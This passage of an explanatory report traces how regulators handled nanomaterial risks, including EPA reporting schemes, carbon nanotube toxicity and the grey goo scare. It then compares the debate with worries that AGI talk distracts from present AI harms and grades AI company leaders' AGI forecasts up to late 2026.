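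Both figures are rough because the catalogue did not separate commercial products from research samples and counted the same chemical several times if a supplier offered it in several sizes. The scheme's coverage looks better when counted by chemical. The EPA identified 91 existing chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form, and received at least one submission on 28 of them. The submissions also covered 12 of the 14 materials that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had chosen for safety testing.

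The EPA learned a fair amount about what companies were making, but much less about whether any of it was dangerous. Very few submissions included toxicity studies, and many companies marked some of their information as confidential. The agency still called the scheme successful, but conceded that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials". Their reluctance is not surprising, because a company that paid for a test might discover a hazard that its competitors could go on ignoring.

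Compulsory reporting produced far more than voluntary reporting. In 2013, France began requiring annual declarations from anyone who made, imported or distributed at least 100 grams of a nanoscale substance. In the first year it received more than 3,000 declarations covering roughly 500,000 tonnes. Much of this was ordinary material such as carbon black and silica, which a company reporting voluntarily might not have considered nanotechnology.

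The EPA could have done something similar without a new law, because the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 already allowed it to require reports from chemical companies. It used that power for the 2017 rule. It first chose a voluntary scheme, hoping to learn about products quickly, but the scheme launched two years and seven months after the first public meeting on the idea in June 2005. In January 2009 the agency wrote that it was considering compulsory reporting. In May 2010 it told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that it planned to issue further regulations later that year. It did not propose the reporting rule until April 2015. Arnold & Porter mention many public comments and scrutiny by the White House budget office, and Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Promulgates Final TSCA Reporting and Recordkeeping Rule for Nanoscale Materials*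 (2017) describes the rule as the product of more than a decade of effort. More than half of the American delay therefore came after the agency had learned that companies would not volunteer the data.

### When a smaller particle is legally the same chemical

The 1976 Act distinguishes new chemicals from existing ones. A company that wants to make a new chemical must notify the EPA in advance, and the agency then has about 90 days to decide whether to set conditions. A chemical on the official inventory counts as existing and needs no such review. Whether a chemical is new depends on its "molecular identity", which roughly means which atoms it contains and how they are joined.

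In a January 2008 paper, the EPA confirmed that two physical forms of a substance with the same molecular identity were one chemical under the Act. Particle size is not part of molecular identity, so a company that had always sold titanium dioxide as a coarse white pigment could grind it down to 20 nanometres without telling the agency. The Food and Drug Administration had taken a similar view of sunscreen. According to the ETC Group, FDA officials treated nanoscale titanium dioxide as a grade of an ingredient they had already approved, even though the small particles were transparent and the larger ones were opaque. The officials said they knew of no evidence of a safety problem, at a time when few people had looked for any.

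The two academies had recommended the opposite approach in 2004. They reasoned that particle size can affect how a material behaves in the body, so tests on coarse particles may not apply to fine ones. The EPA did not dispute the science, but it was interpreting a statute that Congress had written with molecules in mind.

Even when a nanomaterial counted as new, the EPA's usual method of comparing it with similar chemicals worked badly, because if nanomaterials showed unique phenomena, as the NNI said, there might be no similar chemicals. The agency relied on this method because companies do not have to run a standard set of toxicity tests before notifying it of a new chemical. It mostly kept its existing procedure and added some questions about nanoscale properties.

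The habit that Joly described, of calling nanotechnology radical to investors and ordinary to worried citizens, made this harder. Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, noted it too, and the ETC Group complained in 2002 that companies called their materials novel when they applied for patents and familiar when regulation came up. Both descriptions can be true, because a particle can conduct electricity in a new way and still be no more toxic than before, but someone has to check its toxicity. Qasim Chaudhry, a British government scientist, recalled in the 2009 collection that people opposed new rules and safety tests by arguing "again and again" that nanomaterials were no different from bulk materials.

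Legislators who wanted to single out nanomaterials then had to define them, which is hard because most powders contain a mixture of particle sizes, and the nanosized share depends on whether one counts the particles or weighs them. Weight rises with the cube of the diameter, so a particle 1,000 nanometres across weighs as much as a million 10-nanometre particles of the same material. If the small particles make up only 0.1% of a powder's weight, they still outnumber the large ones by about a thousand to one. The powder is then almost entirely nanomaterial by number, but hardly at all by weight.

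In 2011 the European Commission recommended classifying a material as nano by the number of small particles in it, not their weight, and set the threshold at half of the particles. This covers powders that a weight limit would miss, but it requires laboratories to find and measure the smallest particles in a mixture, which are often clumped together. The Cosmetics Regulation uses another definition, which covers only materials that are deliberately made and either insoluble or persistent in the body. An ingredient can therefore be a nanomaterial under one EU law and not under another. The EPA's 2017 rule applies to solids with particles of 1 to 100 nanometres that a company makes in order to obtain "unique and novel" properties, which is close to the NNI's old wording. A manufacturer has some room to argue that its small particles behave like large ones and so need not be reported.

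Tonnage thresholds also cause problems. REACH applies to substances of which a company makes or imports at least one tonne a year, and requires a full safety assessment only at ten tonnes. World production of carbon nanotubes was only a few hundred tonnes a year, spread over many firms. The US Government Accountability Office (2010), in *Nanomaterials Are Widely Used in Commerce, but EPA Faces Challenges in Regulating Risk*, found a similar weakness in American laws on pollution and waste, some of which apply only above volumes that nanomaterial producers might never reach. It added that the EPA lacked the technology to monitor nanomaterials in air, water and waste, which makes limits on discharges hard to enforce.

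### The cost of finding out

Before 2016 the EPA generally could not order tests on an existing chemical until it had shown that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and exposed many people to it. For a little-studied nanomaterial, the first condition meant that the agency needed evidence of risk before it could order the studies that would provide that evidence. Congress loosened the requirement in 2016, fourteen years after the EPA's meeting with the Rice scientists.

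Testing was also expensive. *The impact of toxicity testing costs on nanomaterial regulation* (2009), by Jae-Young Choi, Gurumurthy Ramachandran and Milind Kandlikar, estimated the cost of testing the nanomaterials already on the American market. It would be about $249 million if regulators assumed that most were safe and relied largely on quick screening tests, and about $1.18 billion if regulators were cautious and wanted long-term animal studies for all of them. At the rate companies were then spending on such work, the testing would take 34 to 53 years.

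Those estimates assume that spending would stay low. Even the higher one is less than the roughly $1.7 billion that the US government spent on nanotechnology research in 2009 alone, so the country could have afforded the tests. But the cost would have fallen unevenly, because a start-up selling a few kilograms of material could not pay for a two-year animal study. The paper favoured testing in tiers, using cheap screening tests to choose which materials should get the expensive ones.

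Money could not remove every delay, because scientists first had to agree on how to run the tests, and regulators who waited for agreed methods before writing rules were bound to be late. Nanoparticles clump together in water, pick up coatings of protein in blood, and change as they age, so two laboratories testing a material with the same name might be testing different things. The GAO reported in 2010 that some of the earlier studies could not be validly compared with newer ones because of how investigators had run them. The OECD set up a working party on nanomaterials in 2006 but did not adopt its first test guideline written specifically for them until 2017.

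Another explanation comes from Seaton, who thought his colleagues on the 2004 working group had asked for too much money. He argues that a body set up to study one problem will always call for more research on it, while a medical funder has to rank that problem against infectious disease, vaccines, alcohol and dementia. By that standard, the theoretical risk from nanoparticles was small. This helps to explain why the British government declined to pay for a research centre. It does not explain why the government also relied on volunteers for basic information about what companies were making, since collecting that information would have cost much less.

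### Carbon nanotubes

Carbon nanotubes worried toxicologists more than any other nanomaterial because some are long, thin and durable, like asbestos fibres. Asbestos is dangerous partly because of its shape. Cells called macrophages clear foreign particles from the body by swallowing them, but a macrophage cannot enclose a fibre much longer than itself. As it keeps trying, it releases substances that inflame the surrounding tissue. If fibres lodge in the lining of the lungs or abdomen, the inflammation can last for decades and lead to mesothelioma, a cancer that is usually fatal.

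Two American teams published the first animal studies at the start of 2004. They put single-walled nanotubes directly into the lungs of mice and rats and found granulomas, small knots of inflamed tissue. This method delivers a large dose at once, often in clumps, so the results did not show what would happen to someone who breathed in a little dust each day.

Craig Poland and colleagues tested the comparison with asbestos in a 2008 study in *Nature Nanotechnology*. They injected mice with 50 micrograms of long nanotubes, short or tangled nanotubes, long or short asbestos fibres, or carbon black, which is made of rounded particles. They injected the material into the abdominal cavity, whose lining is similar to the lining around the lungs and easier to examine. Within a week, the long nanotubes had caused inflammation and granulomas much like those caused by long asbestos. The short and tangled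 nanotubes and the carbon black caused little reaction. Since all the nanotubes were made of carbon, length and shape were the likely explanation.

The study was deliberately small. The mice did not inhale the nanotubes, and the researchers did not know whether enough nanotubes would travel from a worker's lungs to the lining around them. The experiment was also too short for cancer to develop. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified MWCNT-7, a long, stiff type of nanotube, as possibly carcinogenic to humans, and said it could not classify the others. In 2016 a Japanese team reported that rats that had breathed MWCNT-7 for two years developed lung cancer but not mesothelioma. The 2002 warning was therefore partly right for some nanotubes.

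The EPA had more power over nanotubes than over nanoscale titanium dioxide. Nanotubes and graphite are both pure carbon, but their atoms are arranged differently, so the agency decided they had different molecular identities. Some manufacturers were unsure or disagreed, so in October 2008 the EPA published a notice stating that nanotubes were distinct from graphite and other listed forms of carbon. Anyone who wanted to make a nanotube that was not on the inventory had to submit it for review. The voluntary scheme led the agency to several companies that had not notified it about their nanotubes or other carbon particles as required.

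The EPA had reviewed more than fifty notices for new nanoscale chemicals since January 2005. It let companies go ahead under consent orders, which are binding agreements with the agency. A typical order restricted how the company could use the material, limited releases to the environment, and required workers to wear gloves and approved respirators. The agency could also demand tests, including 90-day inhalation studies in rats. Because an order binds only the company that signs it, the EPA followed some of them with "significant new use rules", which require any other company to notify the agency before it makes or uses the same material outside similar limits. It issued the first such rules for nanotubes in September 2010.

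This was quite a good substitute for a general rule, because the EPA acted while production was small, adjusted the conditions to each material, and obtained data in return for permission to sell. But it depended on the law, which happened to treat nanotubes as new because of how their atoms are arranged, not because anyone had shown they were risky. The agency could not use the procedure for nanoscale silver or zinc oxide. In Europe, Santillo reported in 2009 that member states, companies and campaigners were still arguing over whether nanotubes were the same substance as graphite.

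Workplace limits lagged behind. In 2013 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research agency, recommended that workers breathe air containing no more than 1 microgram of nanotubes per cubic metre, averaged over a working day. The institute can only advise, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces workplace limits, has never set one for nanotubes. Its general limit for fine dust, 5,000 micrograms per cubic metre, applies instead. Nanotube levels in a factory could therefore be thousands of times the recommended maximum without exceeding the enforceable limit, although the EPA's orders might still require respirators there.

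### Did the delay do much harm?

There is a serious case that the delay did no harm. In July 2009, five years after the academies' report, Maynard and Seaton both wrote that, as far as they knew, engineered nanomaterials had harmed nobody. Companies had by then been selling some products containing these materials for more than five years.

A possible counterexample appeared within weeks. Yuguo Song and colleagues reported in the *European Respiratory Journal* that seven women had fallen ill after spraying a polymer coating for several months in a Chinese factory. All had fluid around the lungs and scarring, and two died. The doctors found particles about 30 nanometres across in their lung tissue and in the coating. But the women had worked in a small, windowless room with a broken extractor fan, and had also breathed other chemicals in the fumes. Nobody had tested the air. The nanoparticles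 may have contributed, but the case doesn't show how much. Ordinary workplace rules in most countries require decent ventilation, which would probably have protected the women from both the particles and the other chemicals.

In March 2006 about a hundred people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, and six went to hospital with fluid in their lungs. The manufacturer withdrew the product within days, and German government scientists later found that it contained no nanoparticles. The episode shows that authorities could deal with an acute injury from a consumer product under general safety law, without any definition of a nanomaterial.

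Existing law also covered other products. Companies had to prove that new drugs were safe and effective, whatever the size of the particles. American law bans the sale of unregistered pesticides, and the EPA regards a coating sold to kill germs as a pesticide. In March 2008 the agency fined a Californian company $208,000 for selling computer mice and keyboards with an unregistered "nano" coating that the company said killed germs. The gaps were mainly in industrial chemicals, cosmetics and household goods, where companies could usually sell a product first and regulators had to find any problems afterwards.

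The argument is weaker for diseases that develop slowly. Mesothelioma usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure to asbestos. Someone who started handling nanotubes in 2005 would have reached only the beginning of that period by 2026, so one would expect no cases yet even if the fibres are dangerous. In a 2018 study, John Beard and colleagues examined 108 workers who handled carbon nanotubes or nanofibres at 12 American sites. Workers with higher exposure tended to have more signs of inflammation and other early effects in their blood and sputum. They were not ill, and measurements taken at one time cannot show whether they will become ill, but the result makes it harder to assume that the exposure is harmless.

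Researchers may never settle the question for the early years, because linking a disease to a material requires knowing who handled it, how much they breathed in and for how long. Few companies measured nanoparticles in the air before about 2010, and the voluntary schemes did not create a register of workers. Seaton wanted British inspectors to audit every site that made or used nanotubes, and he suggested that some sites should put up a sign reading "Caution – asbestos-like materials in use". He also pointed out that nobody has to be certain of a danger before taking steps to reduce it. An audit in 2005 would have involved fairly few workplaces, and it could have begun without an agreed definition of a nanomaterial or a completed long-term animal study.

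## Does attention to distant dangers delay action on present ones?

Before toxicologists had published any animal studies of carbon nanotubes, the public had heard about a much more dramatic danger from nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler described how self-copying assemblers could consume all life on Earth if they escaped control and used whatever they touched as raw material, leaving only a mass of copies, or "grey goo". In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explains that he expected people to be so taken with the benefits, such as a cure for cancer, that they would ignore the risks, so he sketched a worst case to make them consider both.

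### How the scare spread

For more than a decade the scenario circulated mainly among futurists and readers of science fiction. Then in April 2000 *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanoscale machines posed a new kind of danger because they could reproduce. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control." Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and guarded information, but Joy feared that the new technologies would require only knowledge, so a small group could cause destruction on a scale that had once taken a state.

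Joy was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology, and Markoff (2000) reported his warning as news on the day the magazine went on sale. Joy wanted researchers to stop all work on self-replicating technologies. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied that these technologies were inevitable, and in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) he called instead for ethical guidelines and oversight. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), about a swarm of nanomachines that escapes from a laboratory, then brought the idea to a far larger audience, with a first printing of 1.58 million copies.

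*Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) draws on interviews, scientific journals, news stories and the transcripts of 12 congressional hearings to trace how American researchers responded. Many researchers had borrowed the futurists' language while lobbying for the NNI. Once they had the money, that language became a liability. They had recently seen public opposition to genetically modified food in Europe and worried that nanotechnology would be next. At first they shrugged off Joy's essay, but by November 2000 they were attacking it at meetings. Steven Block, a biophysicist at Stanford, told the journal *Science* that researchers needed to divorce themselves from "the lunatic fringe". Smalley repeated in public that self-copying assemblers were chemically impossible. Other scientists tried to turn the discussion towards risks they found more plausible, such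 as the toxicity of nanomaterials.

### Did grey goo hold up work on toxicity?

A congressional hearing in April 2003 on nanotechnology's effects on society is the clearest sign that attention to distant dangers delayed action on present ones. The witnesses included Kurzweil and Christine Peterson, who had founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler to promote his ideas. The chemist Vicki Colvin spoke about the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles. Granqvist and Laurila conclude from the transcript that the futurists' long-term risks dominated the discussion at the expense of nearer ones. Because a hearing lasts only a few hours, discussing the long-term risks left less time for the others.

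But Congress might have been less interested in such a hearing without the grey goo scare. The transcript mentions Joy's essay and Crichton's novel as triggers for the debate, and Granqvist and Laurila credit the scare with bringing ethical, legal and social questions into government workshops and research. The imbalance was also brief. In December 2003 the NNI held a large workshop on the same subject without the futurists, and its report concentrated on nanomaterials, social inequality and education. The ETC Group publicised both dangers, so campaigners did not have to choose between them.

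The dates also make it unlikely that concern about grey goo caused most of the regulatory lag. In June 2004 Drexler called the scenario an "obsolete distraction". He and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, had concluded that desktop factories without self-copying parts would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to build self-copying ones. The EPA's binding rule came 13 years later, and the delay had more to do with the agency's reliance on voluntary participation and with a statute that did not account for particle size. Toxicology also requires different expertise, so philosophers who stopped writing about grey goo could not have run inhalation studies on rats instead.

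Drexler complained that the scare had drawn attention away from research strategy and from competition between countries over advanced nanotechnology, but he did not mention the toxicity of nanoparticles.

### Nordmann's case against "if and then"

Some of the new interest in nanotechnology's effects went into ethics. By 2009, according to Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, the field had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. They thought most of this work was too futuristic. Alfred Nordmann, a German philosopher of science, had already set out what he thought was wrong with it. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, makes an argument that can be broken into four steps:

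1. Someone points out that if a certain technology existed, it would raise a serious ethical problem. This may be perfectly true.
2. The "if" then drops out. Nobody has shown that the technology is likely, but the discussion proceeds as though it were on its way.
3. Because it seems to be on its way, people appear to have a duty to do something about it now.
4. Ethical concern is a scarce resource, so the effort they spend on this duty is lost to technologies that already exist.

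His clearest example is research on ageing. If doctors could make people immortal, it would be reasonable to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the shortened version of this argument, anyone who doubts that the research will succeed is already complicit in murder, and a remote possibility becomes a reason to fund the research.

The second step often relies on extrapolating a trend. In 2002, paralysed patients using a brain–computer interface could transmit 2 bits of information a minute. About four years later they could transmit 40, or roughly five letters. According to the draft minutes of one workshop, they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann objected that spelling out words through concentration and reading a person's thoughts are different problems, so progress on the first was not progress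 on the second. Meanwhile, ethicists were paying little attention to deep-brain stimulation, which doctors were already using on patients with tremors or depression and which could alter their moods.

Nordmann exempts global warming from his criticism of concern about the future because people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, and only then looked for ways to slow it. The trend also didn't depend on a scientific breakthrough that might never happen.

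Another of Nordmann's examples is less convincing now than it was in 2007. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2006 that because nobody could safely assume human-level AI was impossible or thousands of years away, it was important to consider that it might arrive within 50 years. Nordmann replied that being unable to rule something out is not a reason to take it seriously. His logic is fair, but AI researchers' median forecast in the 2023 survey was 2047, which is within Bostrom's 50 years. Someone who set the question aside in 2007 for lack of evidence would have needed to keep checking for new evidence.

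### What his critics reply

One reply, which follows from the Collingridge dilemma, is that foresight has to begin before anyone is certain. The editors of a 2007 book on nanoethics argued that it is better to raise an irrelevant concern than to be caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answer that this ignores the other questions the same people could have worked on. They are right, but the amount of work displaced varies a great deal. A short expert review of whether assemblers are feasible displaces little, while a whole academic field devoted to mind-reading devices displaces more. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation can help people raise questions and notice values that they would otherwise miss.

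A second reply is that a rare outcome can deserve attention if it would be bad enough. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills ten million people has the same expected toll as the certain death of ten thousand. But this reasoning requires a credible probability, and in 2000 nobody had good grounds for putting the chance of grey goo at one in a thousand rather than one in a billion. At one in a billion, the expected toll of the same accident is a hundredth of a death. If officials accept any number that nobody can disprove, they will always put the most frightening story first.

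The size of a danger is also not enough to decide how much attention it should get, because attention is useful only if it can change something. In 2003 an inspector could have measured the dust in a nanotube factory but could have done nothing useful about assemblers. It made sense to spend a little on studying the distant danger and much more on controlling the near one, even for someone who thought the distant danger was worse.

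Nordmann and Rip want ethicists to carry out "reality checks" on predictions before discussing their consequences. Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011), in *Assessing Expectations*, agree with the aim but point out that nobody can check a prediction against a future that has not happened. They suggest asking who is making a prediction, for whom and why. They also recommend separating the claim that a technology will work from the claims that people will use it and that it will meet a real need.

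Ethical debate can make a prediction seem more credible. Nordmann and Rip observe that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical study of their predictions. In *The Economy of Promises*, the physicist Richard Jones (2008) similarly complains that once somebody says it would be irresponsible not to consider an outcome, people stop asking whether it is practical. On this view, warning people about a technology can promote it as effectively as promising benefits.

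### The same complaint about AI

Critics of the AI industry often say that talk of AGI draws regulators away from harms that AI systems already cause, and some add that the industry gains from this. *AGI Hype*, an online essay that its author describes as exploratory, explains the incentive by comparing rules for existing AI with rules for AGI, both if AGI arrives and if it does not. If AGI arrives, nobody can say how the companies will fare under either kind of rule. If it does not, rules for existing AI would limit the companies' power, while rules for AGI would leave them free to profit from ordinary AI with few restrictions. The essay concludes that a purely self-interested company would prefer governments to focus on AGI. It lists copyright, algorithmic transparency and the concentration of power among the subjects that would be neglected as a result.

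This argument can hold even if a company's leaders sincerely fear AGI, since they could still benefit when legislators spend their time on it. A shortage of experts could make the problem worse than it was for nanotechnology, where philosophers dealt with the distant dangers and toxicologists with the present ones. With AI, a government may need the same few specialists to test a model for both dangerous abilities and bias.

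The weakest part of the comparison is the assumption that rules written with AGI in mind cost companies little if AGI never comes, because the cost depends on the rule. A duty to prepare a plan for superintelligence might cost almost nothing, but a duty to let outsiders test models before release, or to report accidents, would apply to ordinary systems too. A commenter on *AGI Hype* says that many present harms may come from the same mechanisms as the feared ones, in a milder form, so rules for present harms could also help to prevent a disaster. *AGI Hype* accepts that AGI may be coming and mainly argues that officials should consult research from across the field before they divide up their effort, a point on which the two sides are fairly close.

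An incentive to distract people does not show that anyone has been distracted. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's possible benefits. The researchers then compared how worried the groups were about different risks.

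The catastrophic headlines made participants more afraid of catastrophe, but their concern about present harms persisted. They remained much more worried about biased decisions and lost jobs than about threats to humanity's survival. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry, so a new fear reduces an old one.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found a similar preference for nearer concerns. Messages about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern about AI more than messages about extinction did. The researchers argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot easily connect extinction with their own lives. If this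 is right, people who fear a distant catastrophe have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

Neither study measured what legislators do. A survey participant can be very worried about both bias and extinction, because answering one question does not use up the time for the next. A legislative committee has limited hearing days and staff, and it may hear from lobbyists for months, whereas the participants read a few headlines. Committee members could be just as concerned about biased hiring software as before and still never take up a bill on it, as the April 2003 hearing on nanotechnology suggests.

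To find out whether this happens, a researcher could count the hearings, staff hours and bills that a legislature devoted to present and distant harms before and after warnings about AGI became common. A fall in the share devoted to present harms would not be enough to show a delay, because the total might have grown. Even a fall in the amount of work on present harms could have other causes, such as a change of government or industry lobbying against all regulation. The researcher would need to find particular measures that legislators dropped or postponed, and evidence that they did so to make room for work on AGI.

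## What have AI companies said about when AGI will arrive, and how have their forecasts done?

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all given dates for AGI or something close to it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how AI might develop, noted in April 2025 that all three expected AGI within five years. Nobody can check those forecasts until about 2030, but company leaders have also made narrower predictions with shorter deadlines, and some of those deadlines have passed.

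### What company leaders predicted

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he described it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone on a task for days or weeks. He wrote that it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025, Anthropic advised the White House that the earliest date was late 2026 or 2027. That month, Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing nearly all of it within twelve.

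Amodei went further at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that he expected AI to replace the work of all software developers within a year, reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two, and eliminate half of white-collar jobs within five. In May 2025 he had warned only about half of entry-level white-collar jobs, so either his view had changed or Kahn's paraphrase left out "entry-level".

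Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, appeared alongside Amodei and gave a 50% chance of AGI "within the decade". His definition is stricter than most because it requires all human cognitive abilities, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. He said today's systems were "nowhere near" this, and that the field might need one or two more breakthroughs, for example in continuous learning and long-term memory. Kahn also gives his estimate as "five to 10 years". If "the decade" means the 2020s, the two statements don't quite agree, because five years from January 2026 is 2031.

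Kahn reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said we are already starting to slip past AGI towards "superintelligence", meaning AI smarter than all humans combined. That seems hard to test, but Altman's goals for automated AI research are easier to check. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes an October 2025 livestream in which he called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028.

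OpenAI still holds to the second date. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes the goal as an automated researcher that works under human supervision, and reports "strong progress" towards it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has since added that a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text.

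| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | "Powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 | None | No public system meets the whole description |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code, then perhaps nearly all | September 2025, then March 2026 | Roughly right at the leading AI companies, though perhaps late |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027 | None | Open |
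| Heads of three companies, by April 2025 | AGI within five years | About 2030 | Open |
| Altman, October 2025 | Intern-level AI research assistant is "plausible" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Altman, October 2025 | "Legitimate AI researcher" is "plausible" | March 2028 | Open |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI replaces the work of all software developers | January 2027 | Unlikely to come true in time |
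| Amodei, January 2026 | "Nobel-level" research in several fields | January 2028 | Open, with major results in mathematics |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Half of white-collar jobs disappear | January 2031 | Open |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | 50% chance of AI with every human cognitive ability | "Within the decade" | Open |
| Pachocki, November 2026 | Avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable | None, but as soon as 2027 | Open |

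Amodei's best-known forecast is almost impossible to grade, because a claim that something could happen "as early as" 2026 does not become false when the year ends. Many people have nonetheless treated 2026 as his prediction.

Amodei's forecast about code has done fairly well at the companies that build AI. Daniel Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that AI writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, so he has no obvious reason to flatter the industry. But he testified six months after Amodei's second deadline, so his testimony does not settle whether the change came on time. It also did not cover the rest of the software industry, which Amodei's wording did not exclude.

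### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, "according to our measurements", it had met its first research goal of building an AI research intern. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had already described the planned intern as able to handle tasks that would take a person a few days, so the company did not write the definition afterwards to fit what it had built.

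The company reported that its researchers worked more total hours than their AI agents until June 2026, but that by mid-August the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Between January and July, the agents' success rate also rose at several levels of task difficulty. However, people had still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output.

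OpenAI's claim is believable, since an intern also needs supervision, but an outsider can't verify it. The company chose the goal, took the measurements, and did not say what success rate would count as failure. It also had some control over the outcome, because it could move staff and computing power to meet its one-year target. The announcement is therefore better evidence of good planning than of an ability to predict AI in general.

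### Forecasters who do not run an AI company

Panels of outside experts have tended to expect slower progress than the companies, and on some questions they were badly wrong. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record on other questions, when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists' median answer was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. The 2023 survey of AI researchers, which gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, was done at around the same time as the institute's.

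The AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit that Kokotajlo leads, has published enough revisions to show how hard it is to predict when AGI will arrive, even for full-time forecasters. In *AI 2027*, its team described AI taking over AI research during 2027, the year they thought most likely, although their median dates were later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been slower than in the scenario, at about 65% of its pace. In July, with more data, they raised this estimate to about 75%.

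The team's later forecasts were too slow. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was late 2029. He defined this as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. By April, he had moved the date to mid-2028 because coding agents had improved faster than the team expected (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed the team's dates. Kokotajlo told the Senate on 30 September that he saw about a 50% chance of AI doing the whole research process by the end of 2028.

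Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) replaced that estimate six weeks later, on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. They changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on how fast Anthropic's models were improving. They calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

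The new date is also uncertain. The team got a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs of their old model that matched METR's estimate, and mid-2028 when they extended the trend in how much AI company staff say AI speeds up their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some forecasters are overreacting. He also argues that they should have revised their dates months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration.

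Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and later safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed development. By superintelligence he meant systems much better than humans at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of controlling. He was speaking for himself, but he had recently joined OpenAI's board, so he is not fully independent.

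The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord expects a longer wait. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he gave a median of 2038 for "transformative AI", which he defines as AI that is capable of taking over the world and has doubled the pace of scientific progress. He doubts that AI improving itself would set off an intelligence explosion, partly because the field may need rare creative ideas as well as many small adjustments. But he would not rule out nine months. Ord gave his estimate four months before the METR report, so he may have changed it since.

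Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks the date is irrelevant because language models will never reach human-level intelligence. In his view, they cannot predict the consequences of actions in the physical world, which is why nobody has a robot butler. According to Kahn, LeCun left Meta to found a company that trains models on video instead, so he has a stake in this argument.

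Forecasts again differ partly because they are about different milestones. A person could, without contradiction, expect AI to do AI research on its own in 2027 and to change most workplaces only in the 2040s.

### Is AI progress speeding up?

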